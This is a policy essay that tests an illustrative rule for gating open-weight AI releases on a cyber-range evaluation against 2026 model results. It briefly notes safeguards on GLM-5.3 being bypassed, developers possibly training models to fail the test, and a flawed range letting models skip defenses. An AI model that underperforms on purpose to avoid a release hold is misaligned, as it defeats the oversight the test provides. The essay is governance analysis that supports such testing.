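The rule below is an illustration that covers only hacking, and nobody has proposed or adopted it. Suppose Congress had passed it in January 2026 for American developers and made CAISI the tester. CAISI would use "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI built the test and has since run it with CAISI.

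### The rule

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Completed attacks in ten attempts on "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, no human help and the safeguards off |
| Who measures | CAISI, with AISI's help; neither developers nor the officials who act on a result can change it |
| How often | Each leading closed model within 30 days of its announcement; the open-closed gap every three months |
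| Soft trigger | A closed model completes at least one attempt |
| Soft response | Within two weeks, CAISI publishes the result and a forecast, and officials warn software makers and draft the testing order |
| Forecast | The closed model's announcement date, plus the shortest gap in the latest estimate for hacking |
| Hard trigger | The forecast date is three months away or less |
| Hard response | Developers must submit new open-weight models above 10^24 training operations, and major updates to them, for a test of up to 30 days before publishing the weights. If a model completes an attempt, its weights stay closed for 60 days. Officials must reconsider within a week if an equally capable model is already public |
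| Default action | The hard stage starts on its date without anyone's approval. A hold ends after 60 days unless the government has gone to court to extend it |
| Override | Congress can vote to suspend the hard stage for 90 days at a time |
| Relaxing the rule | The hard stage ends if the longest gap in the estimate passes and no open model has completed an attempt. It also ends if the best open model fails all of 100 attempts against the defenses that ordinary companies then use |
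| Review of the rule | Every six months, and within 30 days of an open model completing an attempt |

The threshold of one completed attack in ten is low because a real attacker can keep trying. The hard stage starts three months before the forecast date because a well-prepared government needs about two months to test a model, decide and act, which leaves a month to spare. Training compute determines only which models get tested. The rule covers updates because GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking without a new main training run.

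### What would have happened

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* records the first completion. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and it finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model in that evaluation, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That result would not have changed the forecast, but it showed that more than one company could build such a model.

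Counting from April 7, AISI's gap of four to seven months would put the first open model to do the same between August 7 and November 7. The table shows what the rule would have required if it had applied to every developer.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the rule would have required | Time until Kimi K3's weights were public | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | Soft stage: a forecast, warnings and a draft order | 111 days | Officials' time and some needless warnings |
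| May 7 | The forecast date was three months away | Hard stage: a test before each open release | 81 days | Weeks of delay per model, until November 7 at the latest |
| June 16 | Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps | A test, then clearance | 41 days | About three weeks' delay |
| July 23 | Testers reported that Kimi K3 had completed 1 attempt in 10 | A hold until September 21 | 4 days | Two months without the model |
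| July 27 | Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights | A review of the threshold by August 22 | None | Officials' time |

Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days before the forecast window opened, but the hard stage would already have been in force for almost three months by then.

The rule would not have stopped Kimi K3, however, because American rules don't bind Moonshot. MacCarthy would extend enforcement to American hosting sites and cloud companies, which would have made the model harder to obtain but still available. There is also no sign that any American developer had an open model ready that summer that could complete the range. The rule's main benefit in 2026 would have been giving defenders 111 days' warning. The hold would have mattered if an American company had decided to publish the weights of one of its strongest models.

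Once anyone could download Kimi K3, holding back an American model that was no better at hacking would have prevented little. The review due by August 22 would have had to replace the threshold with a harder one.

### Did later open models confirm the result?

Kimi K3's one completion in ten attempts could be luck, and it averaged only 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On another test, it took over the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because Moonshot was still hosting the model.

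A second evaluator, Irregular, also saw clear progress. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model much more reliable in long attacks than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 kept track of what it had already broken into and recovered when an approach failed. But on a task that involved searching for new flaws, it found no confirmed way to do damage.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. It scored 54.4 percent on the exploit test where Kimi K3 had scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4 percent. KrASIA adds that Z.ai considered the model better at finding and checking flaws than at carrying out a complete attack. In September, CAISI called it the open-weight model most capable of hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least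 once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

By November the company Vals had found that a DeepSeek model was only slightly behind Daybreak, OpenAI's restricted-access hacking model, in hacking tests, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). These tests differ from "The Last Ones", so their results can't be converted into a number of completed attempts. But they make it unlikely that Kimi K3's completion was a fluke that other open models could not repeat.

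Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 was also a small test of a hold. Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and, Axios reported, held back the weights for two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards. In September, Fasano and colleagues still got past those safeguards most of the time. The two weeks may have helped in other ways, but a hold is probably wasted if the developer uses it to strengthen safeguards that users can remove.

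### Was the April alarm false?

Skeptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes one of their arguments in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI itself judged that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

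AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, which was a narrower claim than the public alarm suggested. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, so completing it doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run bank. Someone who thinks attacks on weakly defended networks don't justify delaying a release should want a harder test, but could still support the soft stage because it restricts nobody.

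Testing is cheap. Ten attempts cost about $850 at the price AISI gave for Opus 4.6. The delay is a much greater burden. UK AISI and CAISI published partial results for Kimi K3 a week after its launch, but CAISI took 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to complete its full assessment. A false forecast could have imposed similar delays on every large open release for six months.

Those delays would have affected the American developers whom many officials want to help. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy and that the United States has no open alternative that competes on price and performance.

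Defenders would lose something too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, arguing that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both may be right, since Hugging Face, unlike most hospitals, has engineers who can deploy a new model in a day.

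### What if officials had chosen other numbers?

AISI did not publish its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap until July. With its earlier estimate of six to ten months, the rule would have forecast an open model no earlier than October 7. The hard stage would have begun on July 7, only 20 days before Moonshot published the weights. Those 20 days would have been enough for the short test Kimi K3 received, but not for the full 30 days the rule allows.

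The table varies the gap and the threshold. For the harder threshold of five completions in ten, it uses a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed 6 attempts, as The Decoder reported in May. The last row uses Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI reported on in December.

| Threshold | Gap used | Open model expected from | Hard stage starts | Effect on Kimi K3, if the rule applied to it |
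|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 completion in 10 | 4 months | August 7 | May 7 | Held, with 81 days' notice |
| 1 completion in 10 | 6 months | October 7 | July 7 | Held, with 20 days' notice |
| 1 completion in 10 | 7 months | November 7 | August 7 | Published 11 days before the hard stage |
| 1 completion in 10 | 10 months | February 7, 2027 | November 7 | Published 103 days before the hard stage |
| 5 completions in 10 | 4 months | September | June | Tested and cleared |
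| 5 completions in 10 | 7 months | December | September | Published without a test |
| Solving Zero Energy | 4 months | April 2027 | January 2027 | Published without a test |

The result therefore depends heavily on the gap. A three-month error in the estimate can mean no notice instead of almost three months. In June, officials had reason to expect a longer gap than usual because Epoch AI had found that Mythos Preview was well ahead of trend, but the first open model to complete the range arrived after about three and a half months. This is why the rule uses the shortest gap in the estimate. Starting mandatory testing as soon as the soft trigger fires would be safer still, but it would add another month or more of tests on harmless models.

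The measured gap also depends on what counts as catching up. By average steps, Kimi K3 was closest to Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. If catching up means completing at least one attempt, Kimi K3 caught up with Mythos Preview in less than four months, although it completed fewer attempts.

Luck matters as well when the threshold is a single completion. If a model has a true 10 percent chance of completing each attempt, the chance that it fails all ten is

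0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent.

Such a model would avoid the hold about one time in three. A developer allowed to submit it for three separate tests would have a 72 percent chance of avoiding the hold at least once. CAISI should therefore count every attempt by the same model, including those from earlier tests, and treat a slightly changed version as the same model.

### When should the rule relax?

A rule with the same level for entry and exit would switch on and off by chance. Suppose the hard stage began when the best open model completed one attempt in ten and ended when it completed none in the next ten. Even if the model's true success rate stayed at 10 percent, the restriction would end about a third of the time. Another test a few months later would probably bring it back.

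The illustrative rule avoids this by setting its exit level well below its entry level. The hard response applies at one completion in ten attempts, but the rule relaxes only after 100 failures in a row. By the rule of three used for incident counts, 100 straight failures suggest that the true success rate is below about 3 percent. A model with a true rate of 10 percent would pass this exit test by luck about once in 38,000 tests. At GLM-5.2's price in AISI's study, 100 attempts would cost about $4,600, so the extra certainty is affordable.

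Models don't usually get worse at hacking, so the exit test has to measure improvements in defense. CAISI would add the protections that ordinary companies use to a copy of the network, and run the best open model against it. The choice of protections would be contentious, because if CAISI copied the defenses of a large bank, the rule would relax while small businesses were still exposed. CAISI should publish its choice before the test and keep reporting results on the original network.

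The other exit applies if the forecast was wrong. If no open model had completed an attempt by November 7, the last date in the four-to-seven-month window, the hard stage would have ended without anyone having to argue for ending it. CAISI could restart the stage only with a new forecast based on a new result.

Neither exit fits what happened in July, when an open model reached the threshold and its weights became public. The August review would have had to raise the threshold, which is a separate decision from relaxing the rule.

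### A rule written after the events

Testing the rule on 2026 gives only weak evidence that it works, because its author already knew what happened. "The Last Ones" looks like a good choice partly because Mythos Preview completed it in April and Kimi K3 followed in July. In January, another range might have looked just as sensible, and perhaps no model would have completed it all year, or several would have already. The three-month lead has the same problem. With a two-month lead and the six-month gap, the hard stage would have started on August 7, after Kimi K3's weights were public.

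This exercise also follows only one range through one year, whereas fisheries scientists run a candidate rule through many simulated futures. And companies would have behaved differently under a real rule. Testers could assess Kimi K3 before its weights were public because Moonshot had already launched it as a service. A developer that knew a completed attack would trigger a 60-day hold might train its model to fail on networks like this one, or release the service and the weights on the same day.

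The record shows when a warning would have arrived, but not whether software makers would have acted on it or how many attacks the rule would have prevented.

A fairer test is to write the next forecast before the result is known, starting from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a range with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* had reported it as the best model on "The Last Ones" in July. The new range can therefore distinguish between models that the old one no longer can.

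AISI's cyber range would need repairs before its results could be used to decide whether a developer may publish. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a router mistake that let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A developer facing a hold on release could fairly object to any of these problems. A run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168, so repeating the test on a corrected network would be quick and inexpensive.

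If AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months is counted from its announcement on December 1, an open model should solve Zero Energy between April 1 and July 1, 2027. The hard stage would start on January 1. The rule counts from the model's announcement, however, and GPT-6 Astra came out before AISI published its result, so all these dates would be earlier under the rule. If no open model has solved the range by July 2027, the gap was longer than AISI estimated. If one solves it in February, even the shortest gap in the estimate was too long, as it was for Kimi K3.
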